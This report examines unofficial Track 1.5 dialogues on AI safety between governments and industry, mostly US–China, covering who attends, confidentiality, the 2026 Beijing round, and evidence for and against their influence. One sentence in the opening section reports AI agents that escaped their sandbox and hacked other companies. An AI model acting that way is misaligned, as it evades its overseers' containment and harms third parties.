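# Track 1.5 dialogue between governments and industry on AI safety: achievements and limits

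## What a Track 1.5 dialogue is and who holds them on AI

A Track 1.5 dialogue is an unofficial meeting where serving government officials talk with private individuals such as company staff, scientists, former diplomats and think-tank researchers. The officials usually do not speak for their governments, and nothing they say is binding. States and private hosts have held such meetings for decades on nuclear weapons, trade and regional conflicts. Since the late 2010s they have also held them on artificial intelligence (AI), most often between the United States and China.

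The format is useful for AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Governments make agreements with one another, but the companies that build advanced AI, universities and research organisations have much of the knowledge about it. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, made this point in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, and urged Washington and Beijing to draw on that expertise while making the decisions themselves. People disagree about how much the unofficial meetings achieve. Some of those who run or study them believe that they prepare agreements between governments. Others think that only official talks can produce results, and a third group wants the developers and testers of AI to deal with each other directly.

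Several terms come up in nearly all of these talks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behavior that developers or governments use to judge its risk. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, though laws and international bodies differ on what counts. Kimmel's recent examples include AI agents that escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and hacked other companies, and violent extremists who used AI to plan attacks. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Several now have other names, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out; the Chinese counterpart, which dates from February 2025, is the China AI Safety and Development Association.

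### Who attends, and what they can commit

In Track 1, which is official diplomacy, representatives speak for their governments and can commit them. The first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, were Track 1. So is the dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to establish, after two years in which, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two sides had not formally discussed AI risks. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy.)

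Track 2 dialogues bring together private individuals, who cannot commit anyone to anything. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (Jones, 2015) lists academics, religious leaders, retired senior officials and staff of non-governmental organisations as typical participants. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) distinguishes the two tracks solely by whether government officials attend. Officials' presence matters mostly after the meeting, because they can take ideas back to their ministries but have no more authority than the other participants to accept them on the day.

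The numbering of diplomatic tracks dates from "Foreign Policy According to Freud", a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy* by the American diplomat Joseph Montville and the psychiatrist William D. Davidson, whom Montville names in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy*. The article defined track two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and called it "strategically optimistic", on the assumption that goodwill and reasonableness can ease a conflict. The practice was older than the name. Montville called official diplomacy Track One and so called everything unofficial Track Two, as Jones recounts in CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021). Montville's 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* also quotes a stricter account from 1987, in which track two is "in no way a substitute" for official relations. It is meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the bargaining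 of a formal negotiation. The term "Track 1.5" came later, for meetings that fitted neither category.

Hosts still use these labels loosely. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative co-hosted what it called a Track II dialogue on nuclear security with China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center, at a site the centre runs (NTI 2026). *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, records that the president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body close to the Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese delegation to a "Senior-level Track Two" in New York in February 2026. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the participants as influential experts "with close government ties". The Trilateral Exchange, an annual event in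 Singapore, has no track number in its title, but *RSIS 7th Trilateral Exchange 2026 Examines the Next Phase of US-China Relations* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, reports that it brought together more than 40 senior defence officials, academics and industry experts from three countries.

In most cases, a meeting can be classed as Track 1.5 if serving officials take part and no government formally convenes it as a negotiation, whatever the invitation said. The Singapore exchange meets this test. The Thai meeting does not qualify on "ties" alone, because a person can have ties to government through a former post or a friend in the ministry without being a serving official. The test does not settle the nuclear security dialogue, because it is unclear whether staff of a state technical centre count as officials. Borderline cases are common in China, where the state or the Communist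 Party backs many institutes and associations. The term "mixed dialogue" is often more useful. It means any unofficial dialogue that brings together people from government and from companies, whether its hosts call it Track 1.5 or Track 2.

Officials and companies also meet in settings that are not Track 1.5 dialogues. Executives of frontier AI companies joined the leaders' table at the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), but governments convened that meeting and the leaders spoke for their countries. A government's consultations with its own companies don't count either, because no foreign party takes part. Kimmel would like Washington to hold such consultations before AI talks with China, through a public call for comments like the one it issued on the planned US–China Board of Trade. A government may also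 put company engineers on its delegation to official talks, but they serve as its advisers and the talks remain Track 1.

### Conveners, money and confidentiality

The convener of a dialogue hosts it, chooses the participants, sets the agenda and often raises the money. Bilateral series commonly have two conveners, one from each country. In the classic view of the role, which Jones describes for CIPS, the practitioner is a facilitator who proposes no solutions and helps the parties develop their own. Conveners of AI dialogues can legitimately be less neutral and openly pursue a goal of their own. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives guidance for organisers whose stated aim is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings held beside AI summits and the UN General Assembly. In February 2026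 he told a session in New Delhi that the series exists to help shape the agenda on frontier AI safety, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

Funders can also take part in the discussions. At the New Delhi session, the sponsors included Sympathico Ventures and the Future of Life Institute, according to Digital Watch; Sympathico's founder put the questions to the panel, and a co-founder of the institute sat on it. In December 2025, the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) in Hong Kong supported a dialogue in Beijing on strategic security, including the effect of AI on nuclear security. CUSEF (2025) reported that its president moderated several of the panels. Their participation doesn't prove that funders influenced the conclusions, but it is a good reason to check who supported such a meeting before treating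 its statement as the considered view of two countries' experts.

Participants normally attend in a personal capacity, so an official can float an idea without making an offer, and the ministry can disown it later. The official's private opinion still interests the other participants because of the official's job. Jones notes in Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) that some governments have accused such dialogues of overstepping their bounds and intruding on official policy-making.

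Many hosts apply the Chatham House Rule so that people can speak freely. Participants may use what they hear, but may not disclose who said it or who else was present. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York organisation, applied the rule to three conferences in May 2026 with participants from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea (*Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues*, 2026). The rule left NCAFP staff free to publish, and a month later *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) set out what the American and Chinese participants had agreed on, mainly that stabilisation was the most realistic near-term goal. Other hosts keep the talks off the record. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a separate body, did so for a security dialogue of former officials and experts in Guizhou in October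 2025 (*NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials*, 2025). The American visitors also met senior Chinese officials around the event. Such meetings give a Track 2 delegation access to government without turning its dialogue into Track 1.5.

Rules on attribution protect speakers, but they don't keep disclosed information secret, which matters most for company engineers. *Topics for Track IIs*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, names two dangers of US–China dialogues on advanced AI. Participants may spread information about how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities, which the paper calls proliferation, or they may reveal what their own side's systems can do. The researchers expect many of their points to apply to Track 1.5 as well. A cautious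 company may therefore send a policy specialist instead of an engineer, or nobody, and the dialogue then loses some of the knowledge that companies were invited to provide.

The public usually learns about a meeting from a readout, a short account by the host or a government. Some conveners also issue a report or an agreed text.

### The Beijing dialogue of August 2026

The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Its hosts were the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which conducts the party's foreign relations. The series began in 2023 and had its second round in June 2024.

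About 40 people attended. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists people from Chinese government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities. It describes the American participants as "strategic and business community figures" and names only John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, a report for the state-owned newspaper Global Times, first says that officials from both countries attended, but the fuller list later in the report includes officials only on the Chinese side. If that list is complete, the event was Track 1.5 for China and close to Track 2 for the United States. Chinese officials could take ideas directly back to their departments, while the American participants would have had to pass them on to officials in Washington.

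AI was one subject among many. The theme was "constructive strategic stability", the phrase the two governments now use for their relationship. Xinhua lists AI fifth among six areas for cooperation, after trade, cultural ties, links between provinces and states, and healthcare, and before food security. Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department, gave the keynote speech. According to Feng, the areas of cooperation Liu proposed included public health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, but not AI. The clearest reference to AI risk came from the Americans, outside the dialogue. Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026) reports that they had met Wang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, the previous day. According to Feng, the Americans agreed at that meeting that the two countries should guard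 against risks such as those from AI.

Thornton's delegation, accompanied by Asia Society president Kevin Rudd, also met Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu that day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the meeting in three sentences in *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026).

The published record of the dialogue is thin and comes from Chinese sources. Neither Xinhua nor Feng mentions a joint statement, a specific proposal on AI or an AI developer among the guests. Both describe the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Feng uses the same words for the 2024 round. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) repeats state broadcaster CCTV's claim that earlier rounds produced a range of concrete proposals, but identifies none of them. Outsiders can tell that AI was on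 the agenda and roughly who was there, but not whether anyone discussed evaluations or incidents in any detail.

### Other AI dialogues and the people in them

Most AI dialogues are smaller and more specialised than the one in Beijing. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of them at think tanks and universities. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. The total depends on what counts as Track 2, given how hosts use the labels.

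The dialogue on AI and national security between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington is one of the longest-running dialogues, and is the subject of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) runs another on the digital economy, which includes industry participants. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, also convenes US–Chinese meetings of AI experts, according to the biographical note in Singer and Munga (2026).

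Some dialogues involve more than two countries. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who issue joint statements. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) covers the one they signed in Shanghai in July 2025. A China–Europe dialogue has worked on confidence-building measures for military and security uses of AI, and CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue* summarises its conclusions. Ministers from Finland and Singapore spoke alongside company representatives at AI Safety Connect's meeting in New York in September 2025, as Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* reports.

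| Dialogue | Convener | Started | Serving officials | Companies | Published output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Asia Society; Communist Party's International Department | 2023 | Yes, listed on the Chinese side only | Business figures; no AI developer named | Short readouts | Xinhua; Feng |
| US–China dialogue on AI and national security | Brookings; Tsinghua University | 2019 | Track 2 by label | Unclear | Commentary and podcast | Brookings |
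| US–China digital economy dialogue | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Unclear; eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials | Yes | Consensus text with lists of delegates | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (China and the West) | Senior AI scientists; Safe AI Forum | 2023 | Unclear | Some corporate signatories | Joint statements | Concordia AI; IAPS |
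| China–Europe dialogue on AI and international security | Tsinghua's CISS | Unclear | Track 2 by label | Unclear | Summary of outcomes | CISS |
| AI Safety Connect (global) | Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes | 2025 | Yes, including ministers | Yes | Recorded public sessions; some sessions closed | Communications of the ACM; Digital Watch |

AI Safety Connect is a Track 1.5 event if judged by who attends, though ministers who give speeches from a public stage are not really there in a personal capacity. Its closed workshops are closer to the usual meaning of the term.

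The gaps in the table's company column fit an earlier criticism by Xu and Sun, who found in June 2024 that participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI were mostly foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They feared that such groups would focus on geopolitics and neglect technical safety. They thought scientists and engineers could steer discussion towards subjects like safety benchmarks and testing protocols, and would make it less political. Both had a professional interest in the question, as Xu worked at a technology-policy think tank and Sun at the Tsinghua centre that takes part in several of these dialogues. Some of the series in the table began after June 2024, and no comparable survey covers the 12 dialogues in Concordia AI's newer count.

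Open meetings, at least, have shown signs of change since then. One panel in New York in 2025 included Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, a senior vice president of the Chinese cloud company UCloud, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the two sides raised different concerns. The Forum's head spoke about thresholds of unacceptable risk in biology and cyber security, while the UCloud executive said customers worried most about leaks of private data, according to Communications of the ACM. IAPS had earlier noticed a similar difference among industry leaders. Senior figures at several American AI companies had repeatedly said that AI might pose catastrophic risks, but IAPS researchers knew of fewer such statements from the leaders of Chinese companies.

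Participants' backgrounds may also affect what they think governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people active in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people, drawn from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, are far too few to establish a general pattern, and the former officials may have been worn down by years of failed talks. Kimmel advises the AI safety community to sharpen its message for policymakers with that experience, and governments to tell the unofficial dialogues which gaps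 in government knowledge to fill.

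## The case that unofficial talks prepare agreements between governments

People who run unofficial dialogues argue that officials negotiate better when others have already worked through the subject, though they rarely claim that the meetings settle anything. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, said in a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or a 50-page study on every question, so they rely on outside experts to scope out directions. He conceded that a Track 2 dialogue can never claim better access than official diplomacy, and hoped only that it supplies better ideas. Edelman and the podcast's host, Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the dialogue, think that mutual interest keeps it going even though the two governments do not trust each other. Both countries worry that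 AI could draw them into an unintended conflict, or help terrorists and criminals mount biological and cyber attacks.

At their partner CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, deputy director Xiao Qian describes an "expertise-authority gap" between the outsiders who have much of the newest knowledge and the governments that have the power to act on it (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao adds that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions and that the main obstacles are now political. If so, the preparation has gone well, but more of it may not help much.

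Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track 2 dialogues, makes the argument only indirectly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) calls for official talks that begin with a narrow subject, how to test models for extreme risks, and draw on AI developers' expertise. The part relevant to preparation is Singer's account of the 2024 talks in Geneva. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Hass calls the same meeting "shambolic" and blames a lack of diplomatic groundwork.

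According to CISS's interim report of April 2024, Brookings and Tsinghua had held nine rounds of unofficial dialogue by February 2024. The two governments' delegations still arrived in Geneva three months later expecting different conversations, a mismatch that unofficial dialogue ought to be good at exposing in advance. Hass proposes that the governments themselves align their agendas beforehand.

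### How an idea gets from a meeting into policy

Unofficial talks ideally begin before governments have positions to defend. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who pioneered this kind of workshop in the 1960s, kept officials out because he expected them to bargain, as Jones recounts for CIPS. He instead invited "influentials", people close to power who knew official policy but could depart from it. Track 1.5 dialogues do include serving officials, who can tell the others which questions their ministry is struggling with and stop them from spending two days on something that a law or an earlier decision rules out. Participants can also learn a good deal from a refusal to discuss something. The Americans behind a long-running series of nuclear talks with China wanted to know what Chinese officials and experts would not discuss, and why, according to Pacific Forum (2024).

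Participants speak less candidly when officials are present, and they hold back somewhat even when none are. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* draws on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. It was published by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has supported several of these dialogues, including the one at Brookings. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more frankly outside them, and several interviewees recommended informal time such as evening drinks. Both delegations usually expect the other to brief its government afterwards, and one interviewee said that some dialogues were packed with Chinese intelligence officers. When an official is at the table, the other participants from that country can see that their government is listening, which gives them a reason to stay close to the official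 line.

Participants then need to agree on what they are talking about. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams found early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms, and they published a glossary in August 2024 (Brookings, 2025). Six months later, at their twelfth round, in Munich, they put forward 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side supplied its own definitions of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the point was to understand "why we define things differently". That seems right, because a clause on human control of weapons means little if the two signatories understand it differently, and it is better to discover this in a seminar than in a crisis. Officials can help by explaining which definitions already stand in their country's laws or military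 doctrine. But listeners may take an official's definition for a legal position, so a careful official will offer fewer of them.

Once the terms are clearer, participants can try out proposals. Edelman says that they explore ideas rather than policies and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. One interviewee told Founders Pledge that officials ask a private participant to float an idea. If the other side shows interest, diplomats raise it in the official talks, and if it does not, neither government has lost face. This works less well when a serving official floats the idea, because everyone will suspect that the official is acting on instructions. Officials are more useful as listeners, since they can judge quickly whether their ministry would consider the idea. It may therefore be best for private participants to make the proposals and for officials mostly to ask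 questions.

Unofficial dialogues can also continue when official ones stop. Xiao and Zhu, in *OPPORTUNITIES IN DIALOGUES REGARDING AI*, list this among the main uses of such dialogues. While the American and Chinese governments held no AI talks, members of the Brookings dialogue from both countries still wrote a joint piece on military AI. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, contributed the American part, a way to decide which military uses of AI to govern first, and Xiao (2025) replied to it.

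Founders Pledge gives a more dramatic example from 2020, when some people in the Chinese military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker who worked in the Pentagon at the time said that Chinese officials first raised this fear in Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues, and that it reached the Pentagon's leaders, who telephoned their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was planned. The account rests on one anonymous interview, but it describes a specific purpose that unofficial talks could serve but a joint statement could not. Including serving officials is a weakness when a government has suspended official talks, because that government can tell them to stay away from unofficial ones too.

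The last stage is transfer, in which an idea from an unofficial dialogue passes into government policy. In Global Brief, Jones explains that people can move as well as ideas. Participants sometimes join a negotiation later, as some did on both sides of the Iran nuclear talks. Organisers also like to invite retired senior officials, because ministries know them and will listen to them. For the AI dialogue, Brookings and CISS invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, according to Xiao and Zhu. An American participant in another dialogue, quoted by Founders Pledge, described a less formal method in which former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. When a serving official takes part, ideas can reach the government more directly.

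Even so, Jones notes that officials distrust ideas from outside the bureaucracy, which can complicate their work or loosen their control of an issue. Proposals are most likely to succeed at the rare moments when a government is looking for a new approach. Jones also describes an "Autonomy Dilemma" in which well-connected participants can easily pass on their conclusions but tend to think like the governments they know, while independent participants think more freely but struggle to be heard. Track 1.5 dialogue trades some independence for access, so its organisers have to work harder to keep the talks from becoming an exchange of official positions.

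In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye divides their influence into socialization, filtering and transmission. In socialization, participants come to think about security in more cooperative terms. Filtering carries their ideas into wider debate at home, and transmission carries them into official policy. The distinction is useful because a dialogue can do well at socialization and get no further, and participants may easily mistake their own change of mind for wider influence. Kaye found the South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East, where the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli talks had also held back the unofficial ones. This suggests that unofficial contact can continue when diplomacy breaks down, but may achieve less.

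### Advice for organisers, and what has changed

The fullest advice on running AI safety dialogues comes from an October 2023 paper by Guest and colleagues at IAPS. They proposed meetings of mostly technical experts, from at least the United States and China, to discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. The meetings would exclude official representatives, and they noted that less has been written about Track 1.5 than about Track 2. They acknowledged that their evidence was limited. They drew on two earlier series of meetings, one conference, handbooks written largely for mediators in violent conflicts, and their own experience of AI governance.

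Much of the advice concerns keeping the meeting from turning into a negotiation. Organisers should put technical questions on the agenda, because these more often have answers that participants can look for together, and should send deadlocked questions to a small working group. They should also make sure participants know how little influence some of the others have, so that people don't feel deceived when a company acts against what its employee said. Guest and colleagues favour neutral venues such as Singapore or Switzerland, funders with no reputation for being hawkish or dovish, and participants from third countries. However, many of the countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so including them could make the meeting look tilted against China. Guest and colleagues also suggest a public readout. If developers in each country excuse inaction by believing that the other country's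 developers will ignore safety, evidence of shared concern might weaken that excuse.

Guest and colleagues warn of three harms. First, discussing how powerful AI could become may leave participants keener to build it than to make it safe, so they recommend spending little time on military uses, which invite competitive thinking. Second, participants may lose influence at home if others accuse them of consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. The third harm is proliferation, the leak of technical insights to a rival, though they think this risk is easy to exaggerate because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it. In May 2024, IAPS followed up with a list of safer subjects, such as lessons from risk assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and methods for detecting when a system is behaving abnormally.

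The advice on military subjects fits badly with the best-established dialogue in the field, between Brookings and Tsinghua. They chose national security as their theme and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS (2026). Perhaps former officials and security scholars are less easily excited by such subjects than the engineers Guest and colleagues had in mind, because they discuss them professionally. An organiser who mixes the two groups in a Track 1.5 meeting can't assume that either experience applies.

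The number of Track 2 dialogues has also grown since 2023, as Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) observed in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. Guest and colleagues had hoped that safety dialogues would be a stepping stone to cooperation between governments, and the US and Chinese governments have since begun to talk. IAPS has moved in the same direction, proposing in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* a channel between the two countries, modelled partly on an existing agreement under which their militaries discuss safety at sea. Chinese technical work has advanced too. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to Anthropic's. Participants can now compare both sides' work, whereas earlier one side might have had to persuade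 the other that the risks were real.

Conditions have worsened for participants. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have ever fewer chances to meet, and that experts need to be able to take part without fearing for their future travel or their employers' standing with regulators. Washington has meanwhile argued over whether Chinese firms copied capabilities from American models, and the US Treasury secretary has raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. An American engineer who explained an evaluation method to Chinese counterparts in 2023 risked an awkward question from a manager, but the same conversation might now attract a government investigator's attention. Written limits on what participants may share are therefore more important than they were.

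### Who says that it works

Nearly all the testimony in favour of these dialogues comes from people who host, fund or attend them. The CISS interim report credits the dialogue with "significant consensus and progress". At a public event in January 2025, Brookings linked the dialogue's agreement on human control of nuclear launch to the statement Presidents Biden and Xi had made on the subject. In CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Xiao hosted a discussion of whether Track 2 is "merely talking", and all the guests had long experience of such dialogues.

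These people may be right, but they have an interest in the answer. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, and conveners have to persuade somebody to pay for the next one. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the early years of the Brookings dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Founders Pledge, a funder with its own grants to justify, admits that self-promotion makes some claims of historical success hard to judge. Conveners also have little reason to publicise proposals that failed. Jiang (2026) describes a US–China Track 2 dialogue that called for attention to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but whose points were not adopted in policy. Jones adds that many practitioners "trust their gut" and never set out what a dialogue is meant to change, so nobody can tell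 afterwards whether it succeeded.

Defenders can reply that the participants are often the only witnesses. The meetings are confidential, and an official who borrows an idea from one has good reasons not to say where it came from, particularly if it came from the other country. The more careful defenders also make modest claims. Hass says that progress is "very jagged" and that some rounds seem to achieve nothing. Jones answers "Probably not" when asked whether unofficial talks caused the Iran nuclear deal, though he is certain they helped to set the stage.

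Good evidence is scarce because the deniability that protects participants when a proposal fails also hides the talks' role when one succeeds. This secrecy is not evidence that the talks work, and defenders who can attribute any lack of visible results to discretion will never have to admit a failure. Statistics have not helped much so far. Founders Pledge cites a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt in which official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it, but considers this weak evidence. Unofficial mediators may be more likely to get involved where the prospects are already better.

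To show that a dialogue changed policy, its supporters would need a document that contains a proposal and dates from before either government adopted it. The proposal would have to be distinctive, such as a particular list of events to report or an unusual definition, so that a match would be harder to explain by coincidence. Officials could easily decide without help that humans should control nuclear weapons. Someone would also have to trace how the proposal reached the government, preferably by asking officials who never attended the dialogue what they read and when. Matthew Evangelista did this kind of work for Pugwash, the Cold War conferences of scientists, by following ideas into the Soviet leadership. Supporters would also have to count the unsuccessful proposals along with the successful ones.

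Conveners could make this possible without breaking confidences. Before each round, they could write down what they hope to change. They could also deposit a sealed list of the round's proposals, without names, in a library for historians to open ten years later.

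## The case that only official talks can deliver

A skeptic of unofficial dialogue can accept every success its defenders claim and still argue that governments have to do the work themselves. On this view, good ideas were never lacking. No professor or company engineer can bind a state, release classified information or order a developer to hold back a model.

At an event in October 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, made a slightly different point, which concerns permission more than the power to sign agreements. He said it mattered to have "buy-in from Beijing" and a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chinese experts can discuss a sensitive subject more safely once their leaders have approved it. Kimmel likewise thinks that signals from leaders give "top-cover" to the people who do the practical work.

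Chinese experts have used the same argument against Americans. In the Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue that ran from 2004 to 2019, the American side proposed small cooperative measures at the working level, and expected the confidence they created to rise to the leaders. The Chinese replied that confidence has to start at the top. Their proof was an exchange between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which Washington ended in 1998 after a congressional committee alleged Chinese spying, as Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, recounts. (Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, took part in most of the dialogue's meetings and edited this review of them.)

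Governments have a further advantage because they can release classified information. The US Energy Department tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. Engineers without a clearance can't discuss either in any detail. But American negotiators are unlikely to show China the benchmark, so the power to release secrets is less useful than it sounds. It matters more for warnings about serious incidents, which the official dialogue is meant to carry along with testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

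The US government also has less power over companies than the argument assumes. China's internet regulator can refuse to clear a generative AI service, but American developers let the government test their models voluntarily, and the June order only encourages them to provide access up to 30 days before release. Washington does have some power, since the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. But if an American delegation promised to delay dangerous models, the government might have to ask companies to carry out that promise.

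### When unofficial talks get in the way

Unofficial dialogues never claimed to have authority, so their lack of it is a serious objection only if governments can use them to avoid official talks. American officials came to believe that China was doing this in the nuclear dialogue.

The US Defense and State departments had supported the US-China Track 1.5 nuclear dialogue partly to prepare for official talks. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) report in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that, after years of American requests for official talks, the Chinese began to say these were unnecessary because a regular and successful Track 1.5 already existed. The conveners' impatience shows in the subtitle of Pacific Forum's report on the February 2015 round, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations: Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue*. Washington had already tried reserving a detailed briefing on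 its 2010 nuclear policy review for official channels. China declined the briefing, and Santoro and Gromoll assume that it expected to get the information elsewhere. In 2019 the Pentagon agency that had spent about $5 million on the dialogue stopped funding it. Roberts writes that one reason was that the United States had threatened to end the talks and needed to show it was serious.

This is the best evidence that unofficial talks can do harm, but it is weaker than it looks. China had already been reluctant to hold official talks after a presidential summit in 1997 agreed on a high-level nuclear dialogue, seven years before the Track 1.5 series began. Its experts also gave other reasons, such as expecting Americans to press for details of China's forces. The claim that Track 1.5 was enough came late and may have been an excuse. Ending the series did not quickly lead to official talks either.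 When the participants met to review it in September 2020, China was refusing an American invitation to join arms control negotiations with Russia.

In the two years before the May 2026 summit, the alternative to unofficial dialogue on AI was no dialogue at all. Governments can easily close official channels. The Pentagon and China's defence ministry met on nuclear issues in April 2008, but a second meeting never took place because an American arms sale to Taiwan led to a general suspension of military contacts. Kimmel recalls that China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, describes recent official engagement as having yielded "little other than frustration", though Welch still wants governments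 to build channels now for use when the risks become harder to ignore.

### Which agencies would have to agree

Even if both presidents want an agreement, they need a body to work it out and see that it is kept. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in June 2026, neither government has a suitable one. The Asia Society co-hosts the Beijing Track 1.5 dialogue, so it has no obvious reason to disparage unofficial talks. The paper finds an "expertise-authority gap" like Xiao Qian's inside each government, where the people who know how to test models have little power and the powerful agencies cannot test them properly.

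The analysis divides the work into five functions. The main bodies that it places in each are roughly these:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Judging security risks | National Security Agency; two civilian cyber offices | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; armed forces |
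| Weighing effects on industry | Commerce Department; White House science office | Industry ministry; National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) |
| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry on trade |
| Political approval | President, who has given the Treasury secretary the lead | Xi Jinping, with advice from party commissions and senior colleagues |

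CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, shows the problem most clearly. It has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, and it has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. But it cannot license a model or block its release, and its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first conversation with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence, but he has a small staff in a department that has not traditionally dealt with AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by R Street, a Washington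 think tank that favours light regulation, argues that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

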